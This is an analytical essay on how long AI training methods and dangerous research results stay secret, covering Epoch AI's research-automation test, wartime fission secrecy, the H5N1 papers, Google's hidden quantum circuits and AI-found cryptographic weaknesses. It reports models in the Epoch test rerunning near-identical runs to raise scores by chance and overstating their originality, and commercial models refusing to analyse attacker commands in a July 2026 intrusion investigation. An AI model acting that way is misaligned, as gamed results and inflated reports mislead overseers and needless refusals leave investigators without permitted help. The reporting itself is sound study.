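A method stays secret for longer than the gap between competing releases suggests, because its developer uses it before releasing a product. News reports described an OpenAI reasoning project called Q\* as early as November 2023. If that project already used o1's method and R1's is equivalent, the secret lasted about 14 months, rather than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1.

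A method can stay secret for more or less time than open-weight developers take to catch up with the frontier. A developer may match a frontier model's score by using more data, distilling a stronger model or finding a different method, all without learning the original secret. But a developer may also know the method long before it has enough chips to use it, and so remain behind after the secret is out. Moonshot's search for Nvidia chips, for example, suggests that it is behind the frontier partly because it lacks compute.

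Compute does not explain the whole gap either. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, but by Raschka's count its open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it appeared on 1 December 2026, much further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may have spent less on Ergo than it could have, or lacked data or methods that Moonshot had.

Comparing closed companies with each other comes closer to isolating the effect of secrecy, because the largest ones all have enormous computing power and say little about how they train their best models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's general index, close behind the joint leaders, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If any of the three companies has a decisive secret, it had not given that company's released models a large lead by October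 2026. The companies may have found the same methods, or each may have different secrets of similar value.

### Can AI reinvent a secret method?

Independent discovery would be faster if AI systems could do the searching. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of this, which used a method that two models had not seen in training.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced the method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in January. Under GRPO, a model that writes a faulty program gets one low score for the whole attempt and no indication of which part was wrong. SDPO also uses the error message. Given that message, the model reassesses each token of its answer, and the training program adjusts the weights towards these better-informed assessments. The model acts as its own teacher, so the developer doesn't need a stronger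 model to teach it.

Epoch AI asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days. Each had to propose ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared results after similar running times. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods Sol had copied. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and both presented their techniques as more original than they were. A group using these models to look for a competitor's secret would have needed skilled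 people to check every result.

Two newer models were not a clean test because they already knew about SDPO, probably from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, and the model still fell short of the published result. These models also had difficulty turning a known idea into a working method, which suggests that a leaked sentence would not have been enough for them.

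The experiment covers only one method, and AI might do better or worse with others. It was also harder than a real competitor's task in one respect, because the models had no sign of where to look for an improvement, whereas o1's competitors knew to try reinforcement learning on long reasoning. A company could also run hundreds of attempts at once and keep the few that worked. Owen and Bye expect the results to change, since recent models do far better at this kind of work than models from a year earlier, and Anthropic has already released a successor to Fable 5.1.

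No more than about eight months after the SDPO paper appeared, Astra, a commercial model, could describe the method and help people implement it. Companies that train models on their own internal research could leak secrets in the same way, unless they remove those documents before releasing the model.

If AI systems become able to do all AI research, Scher expects a secret project to need only compute, since it will no longer have to recruit human experts. Other groups could then rediscover unpublished methods more easily. Leaks through staff who change jobs might become less likely, because a company could develop a method with fewer people knowing about it.

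### What defenders can do with a few months

A short delay can still be useful. AISI treats the gap between closed and open-weight models as advance notice of when an ability will be available without the protections that closed developers can apply. Between June and November 2026, defenders with access to Anthropic's model could look for weaknesses that people with Kimi K3.1 Pro might later exploit. Five months is enough time to repair many software flaws, but far too little for a hospital to replace medical equipment that its maker no longer updates.

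Defenders also have less notice than they did. AISI estimated the gap in cyber security at six to ten months through most of 2025 and at four to seven months in July 2026, and its latest results suggest little change since then. A defensive measure that takes eight months might have been ready in time under the earlier estimate, but not under the later one. If a measure takes years, a delay of a few months only postpones the harm.

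Defenders can use the time that secrecy gives them only if they know what is coming. If a company withholds a method but lets outsiders test the resulting model, defenders can learn which attacks have become possible. If the company also hides what the model can do, they won't know what to prepare for unless it warns them privately. A government that steals a method will not announce it, so defenders may believe they have months left when they have none.

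The full gap is also longer than the delay caused by secrecy, since competitors would still need chips, data and a strong base model if every method were public. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 may have delayed R1 very little. DeepSeek built R1 on a base model it had released only 25 days earlier, so it probably could not have finished R1 much sooner even if OpenAI had published its method in September 2024. The secrecy may have delayed other laboratories more if they already had a strong base model and had not yet tried this kind of training.

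## What happened when other fields withheld dangerous results?

AI companies have mostly kept training methods secret to stay ahead of competitors, so their record is poor evidence of what happens when researchers withhold a result because it is dangerous. Physicists, virologists and cryptographers have all withheld results for that reason. In the four cases below, the length of the delay mattered less than what people could do with the extra time.

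| Case | Result withheld | Kept from | Length of the delay | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1940 | How weakly graphite absorbs neutrons | Germany, and everyone else outside the Allied projects | Until the end of the war | Probably helped keep German reactor research on a slower path |
| H5N1 bird flu, 2011–12 | How to make the virus spread between ferrets | Everyone except the researchers, reviewers and officials | About four and a half months for one paper, six for the other | Time for new oversight rules |
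| Google's quantum circuits, 2026 | A cheaper attack on elliptic-curve cryptography | Everyone outside the research team | Two months after the announcement | Very little, since no existing computer can run the attack |
| Weaknesses in internet cryptography, 2026 | The methods of attack | The public, but not the American government | A few months so far | Some time to replace the cryptography |

### Nuclear fission

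Chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. Szilard realised that if each split released two or more neutrons, they could split further nuclei and start a chain reaction. In early 1939 he asked physicists in the United States, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. The campaign needed every group to agree, so it ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and, in April, published an estimate of three and a half neutrons per split. Two days later, two physicists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about the prospect of an explosive far more powerful than any existing one.

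Szilard had more success after the war began. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of how American law might restrict AI research, quotes a history by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who thinks Szilard may have been the first to withhold a paper, in February 1940. The most important result that physicists held back was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor of the kind they planned needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. If the moderator absorbs too many neutrons, the chain reaction stops. The American measurement showed that graphite, a form of carbon, would work very well, and the United States built its reactor programme around it.

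German scientists made a similar measurement but got the wrong answer, probably because of impurities in their sample, since even a trace of boron absorbs neutrons. They ignored graphite for the rest of the war and turned to heavy water, which is difficult to make, and they never had enough for the key experiments. Most of it came from a single plant in Norway, which Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked in 1943. The secrecy therefore helped to keep the German programme dependent on a scarce input that its enemies could cut off.

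This success depended on a German mistake. If the Germans had used purer graphite, they would have had the right answer about a year after the Americans, and secrecy would have gained the Allies little. Quist claims only that the German programme "might have been significantly different" if the Germans had known the American result. Some historians think German officials knew that purer graphite might work but rejected it as too expensive, in which case the secrecy mattered even less.

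Germany was also far from having a bomb for other reasons. As Mark and Scher put it, "Atomic research required discovery, but atomic weapons required infrastructure." The American project employed more than 100,000 people, mostly to produce enriched uranium and plutonium, and Germany never made a comparable effort. The United States later wrote nuclear secrecy into law, but the slow spread of nuclear weapons since then is weak evidence that secrecy works, because the materials have remained scarce too.

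Secrecy did not stop a determined government with spies. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing papers on fission, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Soviet agents obtained the American design, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in 1949.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The teams submitted papers to Science and Nature. In December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that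 would let someone repeat the work.

The board wanted the full papers to go only to scientists and health officials with a good reason to see them. American officials never found a workable way to do this. They would have had to decide who qualified in every country where H5N1 was circulating, and export-control and freedom-of-information laws made it hard to give the papers to some people while keeping them from everyone else. In February 2012, experts at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in May, and Science published Fouchier's in June.

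The board had changed its mind partly because of two pieces of information. Health agencies could use the list of mutations to recognise dangerous strains in wild and farmed birds, and Fouchier had clarified that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air did not die. The first is the harder problem for anyone who wants to redact a paper, because health agencies needed the same details as an attacker.

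The board's request also came late. Fouchier had already described his results at a conference in September 2011, and the journals' reviewers had read both papers. With a check before the experiments began, there would have been fewer people to persuade and no results to withhold. The American government reached roughly this conclusion, and in March 2012 it told its agencies to look for such risks in the research they fund. Flu researchers also paused this kind of experiment for about a year. These changes were the main benefit of the delay.

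No known attack has drawn on the papers. But biological attacks are so rare that there might have been none by now even if the papers had made them considerably easier.

### Google's hidden quantum circuits

Google tried to solve the problem of the H5N1 papers by giving defenders a warning they could verify without giving attackers the method. The method was for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum, much web traffic and the signatures on software updates. A user chooses a secret number *k* and publishes the point *P* = *kG*, the sum of *k* copies of a fixed point *G* on a curve. Computing *P* from *k* is easy, but no ordinary computer can feasibly recover *k* from *P*. A large enough quantum computer could do so with Shor's algorithm, which the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994.

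Most of the work in Shor's algorithm is adding points on the curve. For Bitcoin's curve, *y*² = *x*³ + 7, the sum *R*′ of two different points *R* and *A* is normally

$$
\lambda=\frac{y_A-y_R}{x_A-x_R},\qquad x_{R'}=\lambda^2-x_R-x_A,\qquad y_{R'}=\lambda\,(x_R-x_{R'})-y_R ,
$$

with all arithmetic done modulo the prime number 2<sup>256</sup> − 2<sup>32</sup> − 977. The division is usually the most expensive step. Around June 2025 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, found a way to perform the addition that made the whole attack about ten times cheaper.

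Gidney had published similar improvements before, because defenders need to know what an attack would require. This time he met objections, as he recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within years at between 10% and 50%. If one did arrive that soon, some companies would still be using elliptic-curve cryptography, and a published circuit, the exact sequence of operations the machine performs, might help attackers more than defenders.

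The compromise was to publish the resources the attack would need but not the circuits. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the attack needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, the error-corrected units of a quantum computer. These would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of an earlier estimate. A machine that had done the first half of the calculation in advance could find a key about nine minutes after receiving *P*, while Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a transaction. No existing machine comes close to the required size. The record in July 2026 was just under 100 logical qubits, according to Bischoff's *Why mathematicians are hiding research results in zero-knowledge proofs*.

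Someone who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker and waits a few months before publishing the details. Babbush and colleagues argued that flaws in elliptic curve cryptography need a much longer wait because repairs are slow. Bitcoin's users have to agree on a replacement, and people who have lost their keys cannot move their coins to it. The researchers also wanted their warning to be credible, because an unsupported claim that someone can break Bitcoin could itself damage confidence in the currency (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*). Google consulted the American government and urged other research teams to follow its example.

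### How the proof worked, and how it failed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that someone has a solution without showing the solution. In a small example from the security company Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, a person proves that they know two numbers that add up to 5, and the reader learns nothing about whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google proved that it had a circuit of a certain size that adds points correctly:

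1. The researchers wrote and published a checking program that takes a secret circuit as its input.
2. The program computes a short fingerprint of the circuit, which ties the proof to that exact circuit.
3. It uses the circuit's own data to generate 9,024 random tests, so that the researchers cannot choose easy ones.
4. It simulates the circuit on each test, checks the answers, and counts the qubits and operations.
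5. Separate software, called a zero-knowledge virtual machine, produces a short proof that the program ran to the end without an error. Anyone can check this proof in place of the circuit.

An ordinary computer can run these tests because the addition uses only operations that it can simulate on definite bits. If a circuit gave wrong answers for a fraction *ε* of all inputs, the chance that it would pass every test is

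$$
(1-\varepsilon)^{9024}.
$$

A circuit that fails on 1% of inputs has a chance of passing below 10<sup>−39</sup>. One that fails on 0.01% would pass about 40% of the time, but Shor's algorithm can tolerate such rare errors.

The checking program was flawed, although the mathematics was sound. About two weeks after Google's announcement, Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits produced a proof that passed as valid even though it described a circuit that cannot exist.

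| Proof | Qubits | Toffoli gates | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 17 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 17 million |
| Trail of Bits' forgery | 1,164 | 0 | 8.3 million |

A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. These gates are slow on quantum hardware, so their number largely determines how long an attack takes. Google's program did not check that every operation in the secret file had a valid code. Ryan chose invalid codes that made the program carry out a Toffoli gate but skip the line that counted it.

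The program also let one qubit serve as both inputs and the output of the same gate. The gate replaces its target *t* with *t* ⊕ (*a* ∧ *b*), where *a* and *b* are the inputs. If all three are the same qubit *q*, the result is *q* ⊕ *q* = 0, which erases *q*'s value. A real quantum circuit cannot do this because each of its gates must be reversible. Erasing qubits this way let Ryan avoid the many extra qubits and operations that designers use to clear old results properly.

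Google fixed the program, and the flaws did not affect its estimates. Ryan found the flaws because Google had published the checking code with good instructions, which partly made up for keeping the circuit secret. But readers of such a proof must still trust software, and someone could have used the same flaws to forge a proof and start a panic about Bitcoin.

### The rediscovery

The secret ended on 1 June 2026, two months after the announcement, when André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria worked out and published circuits of similar size. The circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5% to 10% fewer Toffoli gates. The paper also describes a version that works for any prime field. Bischoff writes that the secret lasted only a few days, but by Gidney's dates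 it lasted two months.

Google had published the main clue itself. Four months before the proof, Gidney's team had described, in a paper about an unrelated quantum algorithm, a way to multiply numbers with fewer qubits. Multiplication is a large part of adding points, and Schrottenloher applied the method to it. Gidney had expected this, and writes that secrets are "contagious" because keeping one requires keeping others.

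After this experience Gidney concluded that researchers should publish openly, which is the opposite of what the paper he co-wrote had recommended. Besides the clues in earlier papers, he gives three reasons:

- **Attention.** Few people work on quantum computing, and an announcement that someone is hiding a solution could multiply the number working on that problem a hundredfold.
- **Knowing that a solution exists.** The statistician George Dantzig once solved two open problems because he mistook them for homework. People search harder when they know there is something to find.
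- **Coercion.** The proof tells criminals and governments whom to threaten for the answer.

There is good evidence for the first reason. Google's paper led directly to a public contest to design smaller circuits for the same task, which *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes. But publishing the circuits would also have attracted attention, and it would have given competitors a better design to start from. The contest therefore shows that Google failed to keep people away from the problem, but not that secrecy made attacks easier than publication would have.

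The timing fits the second reason. Nobody published a result matching Google's in the four months between the multiplication paper's publication and Google's announcement, but Schrottenloher published one within two months of the announcement. One case cannot settle the question, though, because the multiplication paper also needed time to reach people. The third reason matters little while nobody has a machine that could run the circuits, because Gidney's example assumes that such machines exist.

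Withholding the circuits did little to stop attackers or to hinder defenders. An attacker who had the circuits would still lack a computer that could run them, and defenders could plan using only the estimate of the computing resources an attack would need. Google's warning was useful, and it would have been just as useful if the circuits had been published with it. Trail of Bits adds that an embargo is supposed to end, because defenders and other researchers eventually benefit from the details, but Google gave no date for releasing them.

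### Weaknesses that AI models found

In a more serious case, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies did not expect an "immediate and widespread threat", but urged industry to upgrade quickly. The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on problems that should be hard even for quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA asked these operators to list the algorithms they use and identify equipment they cannot update.

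Sabin (2026) notes in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agencies named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), confirming that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings.

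Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer called the discovery new and valid.

Nobody has officially said which algorithms are weak. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). These two systems protect most web traffic and online payments, and post-quantum cryptography is meant to replace both. *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) notes that the NSA's guidance does not call either one broken. The agency even suggests RSA with longer keys as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet change,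 which would be odd advice if it expected RSA to be broken soon.

It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weakness. If they found the same one within a few months of each other, a third developer could probably find it too. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find. Both possibilities suggest that the secret will not last long, and the companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs."

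### How much time the secrecy has to provide

Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Most organisations will take longer. Matishak and Martin report that a June 2026 executive order gives federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change their digital signatures.

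Recent open-weight models have matched released closed models within two to eight months. The models in this case are unreleased, so open-weight models should take longer to match them, but the delay would have to be several times longer to protect the slower agencies. Someone would also have to search for the weakness with a comparable model, and finding it may take luck or skill. The secrecy seems likely to protect organisations that move within a year or so, and much less likely to protect those that wait for the deadline.

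Secrecy also does little to protect messages that adversaries have already intercepted. The NSA warns that they are collecting encrypted data now to read later. A delay postpones the reading, but new encryption cannot protect the copies they already have. It can protect new messages and prevent forged signatures if it is adopted in time.

Anthropic published a less urgent result in full. Its models had also found a new theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards. The company showed the work privately to several cryptographers in November and published it on 30 November, together with an independent group's finding that the attack needs more computation than known attacks. The two companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to this attack. Full publication after a short private review made sense because nobody could use the attack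 and other researchers could help assess it.

Even this careful process caused alarm. The reviewing group's new website listed respected cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel (2026) describes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* how this convinced many people that something terrible had happened. Knodel blames impatient commentators more than the group, and thinks cryptography needs more such institutions. Setting up the group months earlier, when there was nothing to announce, might have helped.

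### Withholding a result or stopping the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, accepts that companies should be careful about disclosing attacks on systems in use, but she objects to slowing down the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If honest researchers stop trying, adversaries may find the weaknesses first. Goldwasser also doubts that anyone can contain mathematical discoveries within one country or a few companies. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in more cryptography, though her argument does not depend on that interest.

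In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI quote Goldwasser in support of testing their models on cryptography, but they are also strengthening safeguards so that their models will not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used systems. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems that might break cryptography. The joint statement does not mention such an instruction.

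If the report is accurate, OpenAI may have stopped open-ended exploration while a small team continues to run controlled tests, which would fit the joint statement. A complete stop would be harder to defend because, although fewer people could leak an attack, OpenAI would be less able to warn the government about the next one. Stopping would help more if only two or three cooperating companies had a model capable of discovering attacks. Goldwasser's objection becomes stronger as more developers, including some who release their weights, build equally capable models.

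### Which of these conditions apply to AI training methods

The graphite measurement stayed secret partly because nobody outside the Allied projects knew there was anything to look for. Google revealed that there was something to look for when it announced its result, and AI companies usually do the same when they release a model. A company could use a method only in models it keeps for its own staff, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next model.

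German physicists also had no easy way to discover that their figure for carbon was wrong until someone built a reactor. Researchers can test most AI methods faster, by training a small model and seeing within hours or days whether its scores improve. But some methods show their advantage only in large training runs. A laboratory that tests one on a small model may see no gain and drop it, much as the Germans rejected graphite. Secrecy may therefore last longer for these methods, especially if competitors lack the chips for a large test.

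An attacker who learned the secret of fission would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and one who learned the quantum circuits would have needed a machine that does not exist. Using a secret training method also takes resources that are hard to get, unless the attacker can start from a downloaded model. The argument for withholding the H5N1 papers was stronger because a skilled virologist with an ordinary high-containment laboratory might have been able to repeat the work.

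Cryptographers can use a delay in publication to protect vulnerable systems, because they have a replacement ready and know which systems need it. A better training method has no equivalent repair, because it has too many possible uses for anyone to prepare for all of them. But a developer can describe a model's dangerous abilities without describing the training method, much as Google published what computing resources an attack would need and withheld the circuit for carrying it out.

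A developer would rarely need a zero-knowledge proof to do so, since outsiders can test the model directly. A proof about the training would also be impractical with current tools. Google's program had to check about 10<sup>11</sup> circuit operations, and proving even that took considerable computation, whereas pre-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Secrecy also depends on everyone who knows the secret. Szilard's first campaign failed because of a single group that was otherwise allied with him, and his second succeeded among people on the same side of a war. AI developers are commercial rivals in several countries, and some of them publish their methods by policy. Their methods also share components, as the quantum algorithms did. GRPO, for example, is useful for mathematics, programming and many other tasks, so a company that wants to hide how it trained a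 dangerous model would have to check what it has already published about its harmless ones.

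## Who gains and who loses when capability-improving research is published?

A published training method reaches attackers, defenders, rival developers and ordinary users at the same time, but some of them can do much more with it than others. In 2020, Shevlane and Dafoe proposed a framework for judging whether a publication does more to help attackers cause a particular kind of harm or to help defenders prevent it. The framework leaves out accidents and the general benefits of science, such as economic growth, so research that helps attackers more can still be worth publishing.

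### What attackers and defenders need

Publishing research helps attackers less if they would have gained the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves or learn it from one another, so one capable group that shares its discoveries freely can supply the rest. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against thinking only of the strongest attackers. A government that runs disinformation campaigns may employ people who can reproduce AI research, but most criminals do not. Many groups that could turn a paper into working code would never have come up with the idea themselves.

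Attackers also have to notice the paper, understand it, apply it and obtain whatever else the attack requires. A published idea is most useful to skilled groups that had nearly found it themselves. Released code is most useful to people who could not have written it, and released weights are most useful to people who cannot pay to train a model.

Some knowledge helps both attackers and defenders. The design of a detection system, for example, helps defenders build one but also shows attackers what to avoid. The blueprint of a uranium centrifuge can help an attacker make a weapon, but it doesn't help defenders build better bunkers.

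How much defenders gain also depends on whether they would have known anyway and whether they can use the result. A paper can alert them to a danger, though this helps little if the danger was already obvious. Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many more people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. A website owner can protect every user by changing the code once, whereas the owners of buildings with master-key locks would have to replace the locks one building at a time.

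### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Shevlane and Dafoe think that publishing a software flaw, once the software's maker has had time to fix it, often helps defenders more than attackers. A fix is usually quick to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches most users through automatic updates. Attackers can also find flaws themselves fairly easily, so keeping one secret gives little protection.

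Much of this reasoning fails when AI misuse exploits people's habits instead of their software. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that habit. A program that detects artificial voices might have to listen to private calls, and it would sometimes flag real people. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make security worse in "a significant fraction of cases".

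Since 2020, AI models have become much better at attacking computers, a kind of misuse that, unlike some others, can be countered with repairs. Publishing a training method is therefore more like publishing a software flaw than it used to be, but the two still differ. A software maker can use a report of a flaw to fix it, but a hospital can't use the formula for GRPO, a training method, to learn which of its systems are weak. The hospital benefits only after someone trains a model with the method, uses the model to find weaknesses and gets the repairs installed, while an attacker needs only the first two steps.

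### A training method and a detection method

Under this framework, who gains and who loses depends on the result being published. Suppose one laboratory finds a way to halve the compute needed for training, and another finds a way to identify customers who are using a hosted model to prepare attacks.

| Question | More efficient training method | Method for detecting misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Some governments might; most criminals would not | Probably not, since few of them see how other people misuse models |
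| Can attackers use it? | Only with chips, data and engineers, or a downloaded model to improve | Yes, by rewording their requests until the detector misses them |
| Would defenders have it anyway? | Large developers might | Large providers might; small ones often would not |
| Can defenders use it? | Only after training a model and applying it to defence | At once, if they run a service and can inspect requests |
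| Does it provide a fix? | No | A partial one |
| Can the fix spread? | Every weak system needs its own repair | Quickly among hosted services, but not to models that people run privately |

A detailed description of the detection method could help attackers more than defenders, although the method looks safer to publish. A University of Washington team met this problem with Grover, a model it built to write fake news so that researchers could study the threat. When the team filtered out the articles its detector recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could first train on many of them. A laboratory might therefore publish how often its detector works but give the detector only to other providers.

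Who gains from a published training method depends largely on who is just short of the compute they need. If the method halves the requirement, a group with 60% of the original amount can now train the model, while a group with a tenth of it still can't. Large software companies can also use the method immediately, and they have far more chips than criminals do. Publication may well help defenders first and attackers later, as training becomes cheap enough for them.

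### Who does withholding delay?

In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) turned part of this framework into a mathematical model. In it, a laboratory has already trained an AI model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can offer it only as a hosted service, give it to selected defenders and release the weights later, release the weights at once with safeguards, or release them with few restrictions. Commey distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, who can steal a model or find a substitute, from opportunistic ones, who use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are many independent organisations.

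While the laboratory withholds the weights, group *i* looks for an adequate substitute. It has a constant chance of finding one at any moment, given by the rate *λ<sub>i</sub>*, so its average wait is 1/*λ<sub>i</sub>* years. Commey counts later years for less, using a discount rate *ρ*. The expected discounted time for which the group has a substitute is then

$$
A_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\rho\,(\lambda_i+\rho)} .
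$$

A faster search always gives a larger *A<sub>i</sub>*, so withholding leaves sophisticated adversaries with more time than defenders exactly when the adversaries find substitutes faster. In Commey's baseline, with *ρ* = 0.35, adversaries take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders take 1.43. Withholding gives the adversaries an advantage of 0.18 discounted years, or about two months.

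That alone does not make release the better policy. Release adds most to the groups that would otherwise still be waiting. If the model is worth *q<sub>i</sub>* to a group, release raises its expected capability at time *t* by

$$
\Delta C_i = q_i\,e^{-\lambda_i t}.
$$

If the research is worth 1 to every group, the increase after one year is 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, 0.50 for defenders, and close to 1 for opportunistic attackers, who have almost no chance of finding a substitute. Opportunistic attackers are therefore the strongest reason for withholding research in Commey's model, and a government or company that thinks only about hostile states will overlook them.

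In a simplified version, hosted access is better than release if the sophisticated adversaries' rate is below

$$
\lambda_S^{*}=\rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}.
$$

The ratio *θ* is the advantage withholding would have if sophisticated adversaries never found a substitute, divided by the extra harm they would do if they had the model from the start. With *ρ* = 0.35 and *θ* = 0.6, withholding is better only if they take more than 1.9 years on average to find a substitute. With *θ* = 0.8, the threshold is about nine months. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, *θ* exceeds 1 and withholding is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries find a substitute. If the other benefits of release are large enough, *θ* is negative and release is always better.

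Giving selected defenders a head start works only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. In Commey's baseline case, the defenders take about five months on average, and a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. In another example, the defenders take two years and the adversaries take three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely raise that rate.

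Commey calculated welfare for all four policies at the baseline, then varied thirteen of the inputs across 2,048 combinations.

| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Hosted access only | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

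Commey chose the inputs to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities and are no basis for choosing a policy. Hosted access is best in 7.7% of combinations when the input ranges are narrower and in 32.3% when they are wider. The assumed benefits of release affect the ranking at least as much as the adversaries' speed. The discount rate is fixed throughout and is so high that harm five years away counts for about a sixth as much as the same harm today. The model is more useful for showing what someone would have to measure, above all how long each group would wait for a substitute.

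One incident suggests that restrictions on AI models can delay defenders rather than attackers. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was investigating an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent. According to Commey, its staff first tried commercial models, which refused to analyse the attacker's real commands. They finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Nobody has measured how often this happens. A provider could also create an emergency exception for identified investigators.

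### From weights to algorithms

Commey's comparison of delays applies to algorithms too. If hostile governments would rediscover a method within months but universities and small security firms would have to wait for someone to publish it, secrecy mainly delays the universities and firms. Both kinds of release are also permanent.

The case for withholding research is weaker in one respect than the case for withholding model weights. Opportunistic attackers can use released weights almost immediately, but most of them can do very little with a published algorithm. Methods like GRPO are an exception, because someone can apply them to a model they have downloaded.

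Most defenders cannot do much with a published algorithm either. Commey finds that immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only when defenders can put the weights to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries can. Even weights can be slow to put to use. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3, which rules out most hospitals. To use an algorithm, an organisation must also collect data and train a model, which could take a small one years. The side with more chips and engineers will usually benefit first.

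Nobody can build safeguards into a published equation, so two of Commey's four policies become the same when applied to algorithms. A company can still offer something like hosted access by keeping a method secret and selling access to models trained with it. The larger gap in the analogy is that, once a method is published, some developer may use it to train a stronger model and release the weights, which would give opportunistic attackers nearly the whole benefit. A laboratory deciding whether to publish an algorithm would have to guess what other developers will do with it.

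### What publication makes possible

Outsiders can check a claim about a method only if they know what the method is. Patel and Han could retrain models with each year's techniques only because the techniques and data were public. But publication does not guarantee that anyone will check. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded this small pilot sample, and the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, independent checking is evidently not routine, even in a field devoted to safety.

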